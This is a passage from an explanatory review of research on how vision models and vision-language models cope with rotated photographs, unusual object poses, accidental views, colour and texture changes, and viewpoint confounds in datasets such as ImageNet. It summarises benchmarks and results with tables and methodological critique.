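Sideways photographs reduced every model's accuracy, but the loss varied about tenfold between models, so such photographs don't necessarily do serious damage to this kind of model. Most of the errors were in the sideways photographs' own cameras. Depth Anything 3 scored 0.02 on pairs that included one of ETH3D's sideways photographs, and 0.75 when Shi and Gong turned those photographs upright. With MapAnything, the sideways photographs also caused errors in the cameras of upright photographs in the same set.

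Users may not notice the problem. The official software for four of the five models ignores the orientation tag, so a photograph can look upright on screen but reach the model sideways. In ETH3D's original files, reading the tags would not help, because they wrongly mark all 34 sideways photographs as upright. The models' confidence was also a poor warning. Depth Anything 3 gave a turned photograph lower confidence than an upright one in 70% of comparisons, and MapAnything did so in 62%, where chance is 50%. Each remedy Shi and Gong tried solved only part of the problem.

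### Rendered objects in strange poses

Most photographs show an object from its canonical view, so tests of unusual viewpoints often use 3D computer models instead. *Strike (With) a Pose* (Alcorn et al., 2019) found that networks that readily recognised such objects in their usual poses misclassified 97% of all possible poses. Its supplement lists 30 objects, of which 20 are vehicles, including a school bus, and ten are street items, such as a traffic light. Adobe Research's *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles* reports that Inception-v3, a CNN from Google, classified a median of 3.09% of poses correctly per object.

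The 97% figure covers the whole range of poses, including some that a street camera would rarely capture, such as a bus seen from below. It is therefore of little use for estimating how often a model would fail on street images. But Alcorn et al. also found that slight changes of pose could change the model's answer.

The failures carried over to other networks. Of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, AlexNet also got 99.9% wrong and ResNet-50 99.4%. A network that fails on about 97% of all poses will fail on about 97% of almost any selection of them, so high overlap is expected. The rate for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, was lower at 75.5% but may be more informative.

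A much larger test from 2022 covered about 1,200 categories and rendered each object in 12 random orientations. One large CLIP model named 32.3% of the pictures correctly and recognised 50.1% of the objects in at least one orientation. The gap of about 18 points is hard to interpret, because a model would do better with 12 tries than with one even if its mistakes had nothing to do with orientation. Dividing the first figure by the second is more useful, and shows that the model recognised the objects it got right at least once in about 64% of their orientations on average.

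### What made some networks more robust

Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on 17 objects, including a fire engine, a rocking chair and a tank. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 classified with over 90% accuracy within 10° of upright, then rotated each around one axis at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5.

The largest Noisy Student EfficientNet was the most robust network, and networks trained on very large datasets generally did best, but the amount of data wasn't the only factor. SWAG, which trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did no better than this EfficientNet, which trained on 300 million. A much smaller EfficientNet with the same training data was only as robust as many networks trained on far fewer pictures. CLIP trained on 400 million pictures but was less robust than expected for that amount of data, perhaps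 because it had no further training on ImageNet's classes. Robustness differed little between CNNs and transformers, or between networks trained with and without labels.

All the networks did worst when the object turned 90° out of the picture plane, so that a long vehicle pointed straight at the camera or showed its top or underside. For most networks, turning the object out of the picture plane was only slightly harder than turning it within the plane against an upright background.

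Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright while the object turned, but the best ones did better when the background turned with it. The best networks also improved when Abbas and Deny removed the natural background. They infer that weaker networks benefit from familiar background features, while stronger ones do worse when the object and its surroundings don't match.

Accuracy fell much less on videos that people filmed while walking round everyday objects. Averaged over the networks, it was 5.2 points lower on these frames than on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs taken mostly from ordinary viewpoints. Four networks, including two versions of CLIP, had nearly the same accuracy on both. Accuracy was 10.4 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although ImageNet's viewpoints are also mostly ordinary. Someone who walks round a chair seldom films it from underneath,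 so the videos contain few of the poses that reduced accuracy most in the rendered pictures.

### People and AI on the same unusual poses

Unlike those experiments, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested people and image models on the same pictures under the same conditions. The pictures showed 51 objects, each a 3D model without a background. To choose the poses, they rendered every object in 180 random rotations and gave the results to the large Noisy Student EfficientNet. They then picked one unusual pose of each object that the network recognised (51 pictures) and one that it didn't (45 pictures, because it recognised six objects in every pose). The 51 upright views brought the total to 147.

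Each picture came with two names, the right one and a wrong one based on EfficientNet's predictions. A picture of a stretcher, for example, came with "stretcher" and "matchstick". Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by half a second of flickering noise and then the two names. No one saw the same object in more than one pose. Afterwards, everyone saw the same pictures again with no time limit and averaged about two seconds per picture. Ollikka and colleagues gave the same choices to five image classifiers and seven models that handle both images and text. They left out EfficientNet because they had used it to choose the pictures.

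| Observer | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Average of five image classifiers | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 Vision | 100% | 79.7% |
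| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With unlimited time, people did equally well on upright and unusual poses, while the classifiers scored more than 30 points lower on the unusual ones. Rescaled for chance, the classifiers' performance on unusual poses was only about 34% of their upright performance.

The choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage, since 45 of the 96 unusual poses were included because a network had failed on them. The five classifiers averaged 54.2% on those 45 poses. On the other 51, which EfficientNet recognised, they averaged 80.0%, while people were nearly 100% correct. Those 51 poses should, if anything, favour networks, so the human advantage is real but probably smaller than the overall scores suggest. The pictures also lack backgrounds, which makes them unlike ordinary photographs but means that any loss of accuracy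 must come from the rotation.

### The exception of Gemini

Both Gemini models did almost as well as people with unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues suggest several possible reasons but couldn't choose between them, because Google had published little about how it trained the models. A VLM receives the two names with the picture and, like a person, can check which one fits, whereas a classifier scores its 1,000 fixed classes without receiving the names. But GPT-4o and Claude also received the names and did worse. Gemini's training data may have included more rotated objects, possibly even these ones, since the 3D models were available online.

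Rewording the prompt had a modest effect, too small to explain Gemini's lead. On the poses that EfficientNet missed, it lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised 96.6% of the objects in unusual poses, yet the later Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the angle of sideways photographs in *RotBench* only 45% of the time. The two tests use different pictures and different numbers of options, but a gap this large suggests that recognising a turned object and reporting its orientation are largely separate abilities.

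### Why people need more time

Cutting the viewing time to 40 milliseconds lowered people's accuracy by about 8 points on upright objects and 29 points on unusual poses. At 150 milliseconds, their accuracy was back to normal on upright objects but still about 10 points lower on unusual poses. Ollikka and colleagues infer that the brain needs more processing to recognise an object in an unusual pose, and that the flickering noise interrupts this processing. This fits a 1985 experiment by Jolicoeur, in which people took longer to name a sketch the further it was rotated from upright.

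They propose three explanations. One is that the brain accumulates evidence, because coarse and fine details reach the visual areas at different times and a longer look averages out noise. Another is feedback within the visual system. Earlier studies suggest that signals travel mainly forwards for about the first 80 milliseconds, after which later areas start sending signals back to earlier ones. A third is exchange with other brain regions, including those that direct eye movements. That exchange probably starts only after about 150 milliseconds, so it can't explain the large gain between 40 and 150 milliseconds.

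The classifiers in this study pass each picture through a fixed number of layers once, so they can't look at a picture for longer as people can. Ollikka and colleagues therefore suggest that feedback loops might make networks more robust. Their experiment shows that people need time, but it doesn't show how they use that time, and it didn't test a network with feedback. The gain from 150 milliseconds to unlimited time may also be slightly inflated, because people had seen the pictures before and could now read the two names while looking. Ollikka and colleagues expect the effect of having seen the pictures to be negligible.

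When people saw the images for 40 milliseconds, they scored about the same as the classifiers on unusual poses but made different mistakes. The classifiers' errors were more similar to one another than to people's. All five classifiers mistook the stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people got it right. People confused a jellyfish with a lampshade, which has a similar outline, while the networks could use the pattern on the jellyfish's surface. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail. However, people also miss fine detail in a 40-millisecond glimpse, and the experiment didn't vary structure and texture separately.

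### Stable, rare and accidental views

A classifier's answer can stay the same while its internal representation changes a great deal. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, measured this directly for nine image encoders. If *f*(*v*) is the encoder's vector for an object seen from view *v*, and *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the neighbouring views, then

instability(*v*) = (1 / *n*) Σᵢ *d*(*f*(*v*), *f*(*u*ᵢ)),

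where *d* is the cosine distance, or 1 minus the cosine similarity. A high value means that a small movement of the camera changes the vector a lot. Michalkiewicz and colleagues called the most unstable 3% of views unstable. They used computer renders of 8,200 household objects at intervals of 5°, and frames from real videos of about 19,000 objects.

They divided the unstable views into two groups by clustering the vectors. One group consists of accidental views, where the camera lines up with the object in a way that hides its structure, as when a painting seen exactly from the side looks like a thin line. The other consists mainly of views that are probably rare in the training data, such as upside-down objects. The encoders' sets of accidental views overlapped moderately, with an average of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their sets of rare views overlapped by only 0.12. This makes sense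 because accidental views depend on geometry, while rare views depend on each encoder's training data.

The next table shows how well a simple linear classifier, trained on each encoder's vectors, recognised new objects from each kind of view.

| Encoder | Renders: stable | Renders: rare | Renders: accidental | Video: stable | Video: rare | Video: accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.6% | 74.0% | 63.2% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 77.5% |
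| SigLIP | 96.0% | 81.8% | 73.8% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv2 | 95.3% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 98.9% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.1% | 88.4% | 79.3% | 99.7% | 96.5% | 87.3% |

Accuracy was lowest on accidental views, but a person might not recognise a painting from its edge either, so the encoders aren't necessarily at fault. Rare views are a fairer test because the object is usually still recognisable. Without the extra classifier, CLIP's top five guesses included the right category for 68.7% of the stable renders, 42.6% of the rare ones and 3.0% of the accidental ones. The extra classifier scored much higher on accidental views, which may be partly because it learned patterns in these renders, for example that a thin vertical line is usually wall art.

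The errors carry over to systems built on these encoders. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses CLIP, described a dresser seen from an accidental view as a book, and a mattress seen from a rare view as a computer.

### Matching parts across views

Lilova and colleagues (December 2025) tested whether encoders represent the same part of an object similarly from different angles. They compared seven encoders on photographs of 15 kinds of object, such as sofas, sinks and toy dragons, taken 0° to 90° away from a starting view.

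The test measures segmentation, the labelling of each part of a picture with the object it belongs to. Without training the encoders further, Lilova and colleagues stored their vectors for labelled image patches from certain reference angles. For each patch of a new picture, they found the 30 most similar stored patches and combined their labels. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over the classes. The stored pictures came from 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° in the easiest condition and only from 0° in the hardest.

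| Encoder | Four reference angles | One reference angle | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 0.96 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 0.95 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 0.93 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 0.88 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 0.85 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 0.77 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.69 |

DINOv3 had the highest score in both conditions. The three DINO encoders learn from images without labels or captions, partly by matching differently altered copies of the same picture. Lilova and colleagues suggest that this makes their features more stable across views. CLIP doesn't fit that explanation well, because it learned from captions and still kept more of its score than the original DINO. SigLIP2 scored low even with four reference angles, which suggests that its patch vectors suit this task poorly whatever the viewpoint.

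Accuracy fell fastest between 15° and 30°, then declined more slowly. Only TIPS lost more than 10% of its starting score in a single 15° step. The test stops at 90°, so it doesn't cover objects seen from behind.

An encoder that matches parts well may still recognise objects poorly from unusual views. DINOv2 kept more of its segmentation score than CLIP, but Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that its accuracy on rare views fell by 19 points on renders and 15 on video frames, while CLIP's fell by 16 and 4. This comparison is rough because each encoder had its own set of rare views. Settling which encoder handles viewpoint better would require using the same objects and views for both tasks.

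## Benchmarks that vary several factors

The experiments on colour, texture and orientation mostly used different pictures and models, so their results can't show whether a given network recognises a repainted school bus more reliably than one seen from behind. Several benchmarks from 2021 and 2022 test the same networks on more than one factor. They use rendered 3D models, cut-out objects pasted onto new backgrounds, or real photographs labelled with what varies in them.

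### What each design can show

Rendering gives the most control. Software can draw the same bus in the same street a hundred times and change only the angle of the bus, so any change in a network's prediction must come from the angle. Rendering can also show the bus from behind. But rendered paint, shadows and reflections may look different from those in photographs, and a network may fail for that reason alone.

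A bus cut out of a photograph and pasted onto another background keeps its real surface. Software can move, shrink, recolour or rotate it within the picture plane, but can't show another side of it. The pasted bus may also have hard edges or lighting that doesn't match its surroundings.

Some benchmarks use existing photographs without altering them. People label each photograph, noting for example that a bus is partly hidden or has an unusual colour, and researchers compare error rates between the labelled groups. The pictures are realistic, and common variations appear more often than rare ones. However, the groups may differ in other ways. If white school buses mostly appear in blurry old photographs, the blur could explain a high error rate on white buses. Researchers can therefore use the labels to identify which factors are associated with errors, but not which ones cause them.

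### Seven million rendered images

Ibrahim and colleagues built the largest of these benchmarks in 2022. They took 50 three-dimensional objects from each of 54 classes, placed them against 25 photographic backgrounds and rendered about 7 million images. They varied the object's position, pose and size, the background, and the colour of the light. In 1.1 million images only one factor varies while the others keep their standard values, and in the rest two factors or all five vary together.

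They then adapted 11 pretrained networks to the 54 classes in two ways. Linear evaluation keeps the network's weights fixed and trains only a simple classifier on top, while fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. The table shows average results on new objects after training with every factor at its standard value, with losses in percentage points.

| Factor changed | Linear evaluation | Fine-tuning |
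|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| Pose | −42.0 | −50.0 |
| Background | −26.2 | −22.1 |
| Size | −22.7 | −20.2 |
| Position | −5.8 | −6.4 |
| Colour of the light | −2.1 | −3.2 |

Pose caused the largest loss in all 11 networks under both kinds of training. Pretraining on 14 million pictures instead of 1.2 million helped only a little. After fine-tuning, the larger set reduced the pose gap by 3 to 5 points in three of the four kinds of network where Ibrahim and colleagues could compare the two sets, and not at all in the fourth.

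They conclude that fine-tuning makes networks less robust, because the average drop from standard accuracy grew from 19.8 to 20.4 points. That conclusion depends on measuring robustness by the drop. Subtracting the drops from the standard accuracy shows that the fine-tuned networks were more accurate under every change. Their average accuracy was 32.7% in new poses, compared with 30.2% under linear evaluation, and 60.6% against new backgrounds, compared with 46.1%.

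Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the losses differ because of augmentation, the random alteration of pictures during training. Shifting all the pixels imitates a new position, and changing their colours imitates a coloured lamp. No simple operation on pixels imitates a new pose, or makes an object smaller while leaving its background alone. The networks had therefore probably trained on something close to new positions and coloured light, the two changes that did little harm. This is plausible, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test it by training networks with and without each kind of augmentation. The coloured light may also have been a milder change than the new poses.

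The colour result concerns the light and not the object's paint, so it is weak evidence about how networks would handle a white bus.

### A simulated kitchen and pasted objects

*Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) presents the Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset (NVD), which contains 272,000 rendered images of 92 everyday objects in a kitchen, under 27 kinds of lighting. The images vary the object's pose and size, the camera's direction, and how much another object hides the main one. They don't vary the object's own colour or texture.

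To separate the effect of these changes from the effect of rendering, Ruiz and colleagues count only objects that a network recognises under a standard condition:

share kept = (number right in both conditions) / (number right in the standard condition).

Suppose a network recognises 90 of 100 objects from the standard view and 60 of those 90 from above. Its share kept is 60 / 90 = 0.67. If it also recognises 6 objects only from above, its relative accuracy is 66 / 90 = 0.73. Leaving out objects that the network never recognised removes the most obvious failures caused by rendering. But some of the effect of rendering probably remains, because if rendering makes an object barely recognisable to the network, a small rotation may change its answer.

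Ruiz and colleagues used this score to compare ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, with Swin, a vision transformer, in pairs of nearly equal size and ImageNet accuracy. When the camera looked from directly above instead of at the standard 45° downward angle, the best network, a large ConvNeXt, kept about 73% of its correct answers, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five guesses. ConvNeXt was usually more stable than Swin when the viewpoint changed, but Swin did slightly better when another object hid much of the main one.

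*SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) instead pastes cut-outs of 614 photographed objects from 62 classes onto 867 backgrounds without prominent objects. Its 611,608 images vary the object's size, location and rotation. The rotation images show the object turned in steps of 20° while the background stays upright. A ResNet-50 seemed slightly more robust to rotation with group normalisation than with batch normalisation, two ways of rescaling the numbers inside a network. Neither method has any obvious connection with orientation, but the difference was small and comes from one pair of networks.

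SI-Score doesn't vary colour or texture, although recolouring its cut-out objects would be easy. Yung and colleagues focus on comparisons between networks instead of absolute scores, because pasting objects into images may itself cause errors.

### Real photographs with one unusual factor

For *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) looked for photographs in which only one factor was unusual. They searched the web with phrases such as "car+hotdog", removed by hand any pictures with several unusual factors, and kept 2,632 new photographs of ten kinds of object. For pose and shape, they also split an existing dataset so that the training and test sets did not overlap in the factor being tested.

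They trained one network to classify objects and another to detect them, which means finding each object in a larger scene and drawing a box around it. The classification score is accuracy, and the detection score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both missed objects and false alarms.

| Unusual factor | Classification (ResNet-50) | Detection (Faster R-CNN) |
|---|---|---|
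| None | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Context | 78.7 | 35.6 |
| Texture | 76.2 | 56.3 |
| Pose | 73.8 | 62.4 |
| Shape | 73.2 | 61.6 |
| Weather | 69.2 | 50.7 |

An unusual pose lowered scores more than an unusual texture in classification, but less in detection. Unusual surroundings lowered the classifier's score by only 6.5 points and the detector's by 37. The classifier received pictures cropped to the object, which showed little of the surroundings. The ranking of factors therefore depends on the task and on how the pictures are prepared. "Texture" is also a broad label here, since a car with an unusual surface often has unusual colours too.

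Zhao and colleagues retrained the classifier with AugMix, which blends each training picture with altered copies of itself. Accuracy on unusual textures rose from 76.2% to 82.1%, while accuracy on unusual poses changed from 73.8% to 73.3%. This supports the explanation that Ibrahim and colleagues gave for the gaps they found, because altering pixels helped the classifier handle changes in appearance but not changes in viewpoint.

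Zhao and colleagues also tested photographs with two unusual factors. An unusual pose alone lowered the classifier's score by 11.4 points and an unusual texture alone by 9.0, but the two together lowered it by 23.3, more than the sum of 20.4. An unusual pose and context together lowered it by 24.5 points, while their separate drops add up to 17.9. Tests that change one factor at a time may therefore underestimate errors when several factors are unusual at once, although photographs with two unusual factors may also be harder for other reasons.

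### Labels for ImageNet's own pictures

For *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), trained annotators labelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12,000 training images. They compared each image with three typical images of the same class and ticked the differences on a list of 16 factors, including pose, colour, texture, background and lighting. The typical images were those a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. Annotators often ticked several factors, so the analysis used only the one that best matched their written explanation.

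For each factor, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared a model's errors with its errors overall:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on pictures with that factor) / (1 − overall accuracy).

A vision transformer with 84% accuracy misclassified 16% of pictures. Its error rate for texture, partly hidden objects and unusual subtypes of a class was 2.02 to 2.11 times its overall rate, so it misclassified roughly a third of those pictures. Pose was among the factors with the lowest error rates. A comparison of 209 models found much the same pattern, with texture among the hardest factors and pose and colour among the easier ones.

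Pose is linked to few of the errors on ordinary photographs in ImageNet-X, but it did the most damage in the rendered images. Both results can be true because the pose changes differ in size. ImageNet's photographers chose the poses in ImageNet-X, and annotators marked "pose" for about 80% of the pictures. Even a dog that faces left instead of right counts as a difference in pose, and few networks fail on that. The rendered images show that a large change of pose is very harmful when it does occur.

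Wrong labels in ImageNet may also account for part of the high error ratio for texture. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that ImageNet's original labels were least accurate on the same factors on which the best models did worst. A mislabelled picture probably looks different from typical pictures of its labelled class, and a model that recognises the object correctly is marked wrong.

### Broad tests of vision-language models

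*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 vision-language models on changes in an object's position, size, orientation and surroundings, but not colour or texture. In the basic tasks, models had to name an object from 90 classes or say which of eight directions an arrow pointed. When orientation varied, GPT-4o correctly named 29.8% of the objects, and most of the other models named fewer than 10%.

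Their robustness score can be high even when a model is usually wrong. One component measures consistency as 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's performance across the variations, so a model that is always wrong gets full marks on it. A version of LLaVA-1.6 scored 100 for robustness to orientation while naming only 1.9% of the objects, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o also scored 100. The main results don't include accuracy for objects in a standard position and orientation, so readers can't tell from them how much of the failure comes from the changes and how much from the difficulty of the task.

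*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026) directly compares models' performance on unaltered and altered pictures. It covers 49 kinds of alteration and 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The table shows the average losses, in percentage points, for nine of the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro tests expert knowledge and reasoning.

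| Alteration | Loss on MMBench | Loss on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Mirrored left to right | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Colours inverted | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Flipped upside down | 10.3 | 4.2 |

Converting images to greyscale did much less harm than flipping them. Inverting their colours did far more harm than greyscale conversion, but inversion also turns light areas dark, so the extra harm isn't necessarily due to the change in hue.

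Some of these losses occur because the altered picture no longer supports the expected answer, rather than because the model fails to recognise what it shows. Saxena and colleagues kept the questions and answers unchanged, but mirroring a picture moves an object from the left to the right and reverses any writing, so a model that correctly describes the new picture may lose a point. Greyscale makes a question about an object's colour unanswerable. Separate results for questions that can still be answered the same way after each change would be more informative.

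The two question sets also differ in how much the picture matters. Removing it lowered scores by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Flipping it upside down lowered scores by fewer points on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, but removed a larger share of the picture's benefit, about 35% compared with 22%.

VLM-RobustBench does not test texture separately, because its blurs also soften contours. Enlarging the picture caused the largest losses, up to 34 points, and strong warping was nearly as harmful. Saxena and colleagues suggest that both disturb the patches that vision transformers use.

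*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 18 newer models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. Across all the models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%.

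Kelly and colleagues don't break these errors down by the objects' colour, pose or texture. "Direction" here includes where a drawn arrow points, which is a different problem from recognising a rotated object. The 40 colour questions test whether a model can name colours, such as that of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The exam therefore shows that current models still make basic visual mistakes, but not whether they have become less dependent on an object's usual colour or viewpoint.

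### Comparing the rankings

The next table collects the results on colour, orientation and texture. Losses are in percentage points.

| Test | Colour | Orientation or viewpoint | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, fine-tuned networks | 3 (light only) | 50 | Not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues, ResNet-50 classifier | Not tested | 11 | 9 |
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, error ratios | Among the easier factors | Among the easier factors | Among the hardest factors |
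| Saxena and colleagues, MMBench | 3 (greyscale) | 10 (upside down) | No separate test |

Changing orientation or viewpoint hurt performance more than changing colour in the two experiments that tested both. No experiment here compares colour, orientation and texture on the same objects, and none recolours an object without changing the rest of the image. Performance can drop only slightly under coloured light or in greyscale and still drop sharply on flowers, birds or purple lemons, where colour helps identify the class.

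The sizes of the changes are also arbitrary. Saxena and colleagues call a rotation of 30° and a hue shift of 90° "high" severity, but nothing makes those two changes equal. A model that loses 1 point for every 5° of rotation and 1 point for every 10° of hue shift would lose 6 points to rotation and 9 to hue at these settings, so colour would look like the bigger weakness. If the test extended rotation to 90°, the same model would lose 18 points to rotation, and the ranking would reverse. Using the same number of degrees for both wouldn't make them comparable, because an angle on a colour wheel and an angle in a picture measure different things.

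Saxena and colleagues found that, in about 30% of model-alteration pairs on MMBench, a stronger setting of the same alteration did less harm than a weaker one.

Changes are hard to match by how much they hinder people, because some don't hinder people at all. People performed no worse in Burgert and colleagues' greyscale test, and with unlimited time they recognised unusual poses as well as upright ones in Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, so removing colour and changing pose would both have a size of zero. It is more practical to match changes by how often they occur in a particular use. A street camera records many buses from behind and very few upside down, so a test for that camera could sample changes in the same proportions. The resulting ranking would apply to that street and might not hold in a warehouse.

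Comparing two models under the same change avoids the problem of units, as it did when Burgert and colleagues compared people and networks on the same filtered pictures.

### From rendered images to photographs

The effect of a change in NVD is hard to separate from the effect of rendering. The large ConvNeXt was right 86.6% of the time on ImageNet and 43.1% on NVD. Its top-five accuracy was 93.8% on rendered objects at full size but 67.6% over the whole dataset. At least for this network, much of the drop seems to come from the changes in view, size and visibility, since it could usually recognise the rendered objects in easy conditions. Ruiz and colleagues still warn that results from simulated images can be hard to apply to the real world.

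Ibrahim and colleagues reduced the problem by training models on rendered images before testing on them. However, the training images showed every object in a standard pose, so a gap of 42 or 50 points could partly reflect that narrow training set. It can't be the whole explanation, because they found comparable gaps when CLIP classified the images from class names alone, with no training on them.

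Unfamiliar viewpoints also seem to reduce accuracy on photographs, but the losses have been smaller. Zhao and colleagues' classifier lost 11 points on unusual poses, even though the training and test poses didn't overlap. Their test had ten classes instead of 54, which makes it easier. The networks that Abbas and Deny tested lost much less accuracy on videos of real objects than on rendered objects, though those videos contained few extreme views.

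It is less clear whether comparisons between architectures carry over from simulation to photographs. ConvNeXt handled new viewpoints better than Swin in the simulated kitchen, while Zhao and colleagues found no clear difference in robustness between a ResNet-50 and a small Swin on photographs. The two results don't directly conflict, because ResNet-50 is an older CNN than ConvNeXt. Testing the ConvNeXt and Swin pairs from the kitchen experiment on the photographs would be a fairer check.

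## Where confounds in collected datasets come from

People took most training photographs for their own reasons, and their habits make colour, viewpoint and texture correlate with the label. Rendering software can avoid these correlations by showing a school bus in any colour and from any side.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes two origins of these correlations. World-induced correlations exist regardless of how the pictures are collected, as with yellow school buses. Sampling-induced correlations come from how people select the pictures, for example if every photograph of a waterbird carries a photographer's signature and no photograph of a landbird does. Random sampling would avoid the signature problem, but most school buses in the sample would still be yellow. Collecting more pictures from the same source removes neither kind of correlation.

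### What people photograph

*Objaverse* (2022) points out that few people would crouch behind a television to photograph it. *OOWL500* (2021) notes that people photograph trees from all angles, but dogs mostly in close-ups of their faces. A test set with no photos of dogs from behind can't show whether a model fails on that view.

A narrow range of viewpoints is a confound only when viewpoint differs between classes, for example if keyboards appear from above and televisions from the front. If every class appeared only from the front, viewpoint would carry no information about the label, although the training set would contain no views from behind.

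Objects also have typical colours, materials and surroundings. A ladle often appears in someone's hand, although the hand isn't part of the ladle. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) found in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* that ImageNet's main factors of variation mostly concern appearance and are specific to each class, and that networks learn invariance mainly from the training data. If so, photographs of mugs in every colour could teach a network to ignore the colour of mugs without teaching it to ignore the colour of buses.

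### Predicting the label from nuisance factors

If nuisance factors were unrelated to the labels, nobody could predict an object's class from viewpoint and background alone. Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested this on ImageNet in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*. They estimated the nuisance factors with BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of a requested class, because ImageNet's photographs come without measurements of them.

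Certain changes to BigGAN's internal numbers alter the viewpoint, background or setting in much the same way for every class. Mao and colleagues generated pictures with known amounts of 55 such changes and trained a second network to estimate those amounts from a picture. They then ran this network on real ImageNet photographs and trained a third network to guess the class from the 55 estimates alone. The third network's accuracy on ImageNet's test photographs was up to 8 times chance.

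Eight times chance would be an accuracy of only 16% with 50 equally common classes and 0.8% with 1,000. Mao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound, because BigGAN may capture only some of the nuisance factors. However, the estimates of these factors could contain information about the object itself. The network that produced them was trained on generated pictures, and on a real photograph it might register an object's long shape as a change of viewpoint. Mao and colleagues checked that the estimates didn't reveal the class, but they describe this check for generated pictures, and the result may not hold for photographs.

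Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, found a viewpoint confound in ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on features from the encoder DINOv3 to tell railway freight cars from passenger cars. They then edited pictures one visual feature at a time and recorded which edits changed the classifier's answer. Editing one such feature, a central view down a receding track, changed the answer 40 times. The confound probably affected few ordinary photographs, since the classifier averaged 96.4% accuracy across the two classes with and without this view.

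### Viewpoints close to eye level

ImageNet3D contains about 86,000 photographs from 200 categories, with hand-made labels for each object's orientation. *Every9D-22M* (Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski, 2026) plots the camera directions on a sphere around the object. ImageNet3D's directions cluster sharply along the equator, where the camera is level with the object. The paper's own dataset, 22.8 million images from videos that people filmed while moving around objects, covers the sphere much more evenly.

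They trained the same kind of model on different datasets to estimate an object's orientation. The table shows how often the estimate was within 30° of the right answer. For symmetrical objects such as bottles, every equivalent orientation counted as right.

| Training data | Tested on ImageNet3D | On HANDAL | On Omni6DPose | On Every9D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet3D | 64.2% | 10.0% | 25.1% | 28.0% |
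| HANDAL | 7.1% | 77.7% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Every9D | 39.2% | 29.8% | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet3D and Every9D | 65.4% | 23.2% | 51.4% | 57.7% |

The model trained on ImageNet3D did well on new pictures from ImageNet3D but poorly on other datasets. Sommer and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet3D's narrow range of viewpoints, since a model that always predicts a level camera will often be nearly right on that dataset. But the model trained on HANDAL transferred even worse, although HANDAL covers the upper half of the viewing sphere evenly. HANDAL has only 17 categories, so limited object variety can hurt transfer as much as limited viewpoints.

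A test set from the same source as the training data can hide the problem. Someone who tested the first model only on ImageNet3D would see 64.2% and have no reason to expect 10.0% on HANDAL. These models estimate orientation, so their scores don't measure how often a classifier would misname an object seen from above.

### ObjectNet: photographs to order

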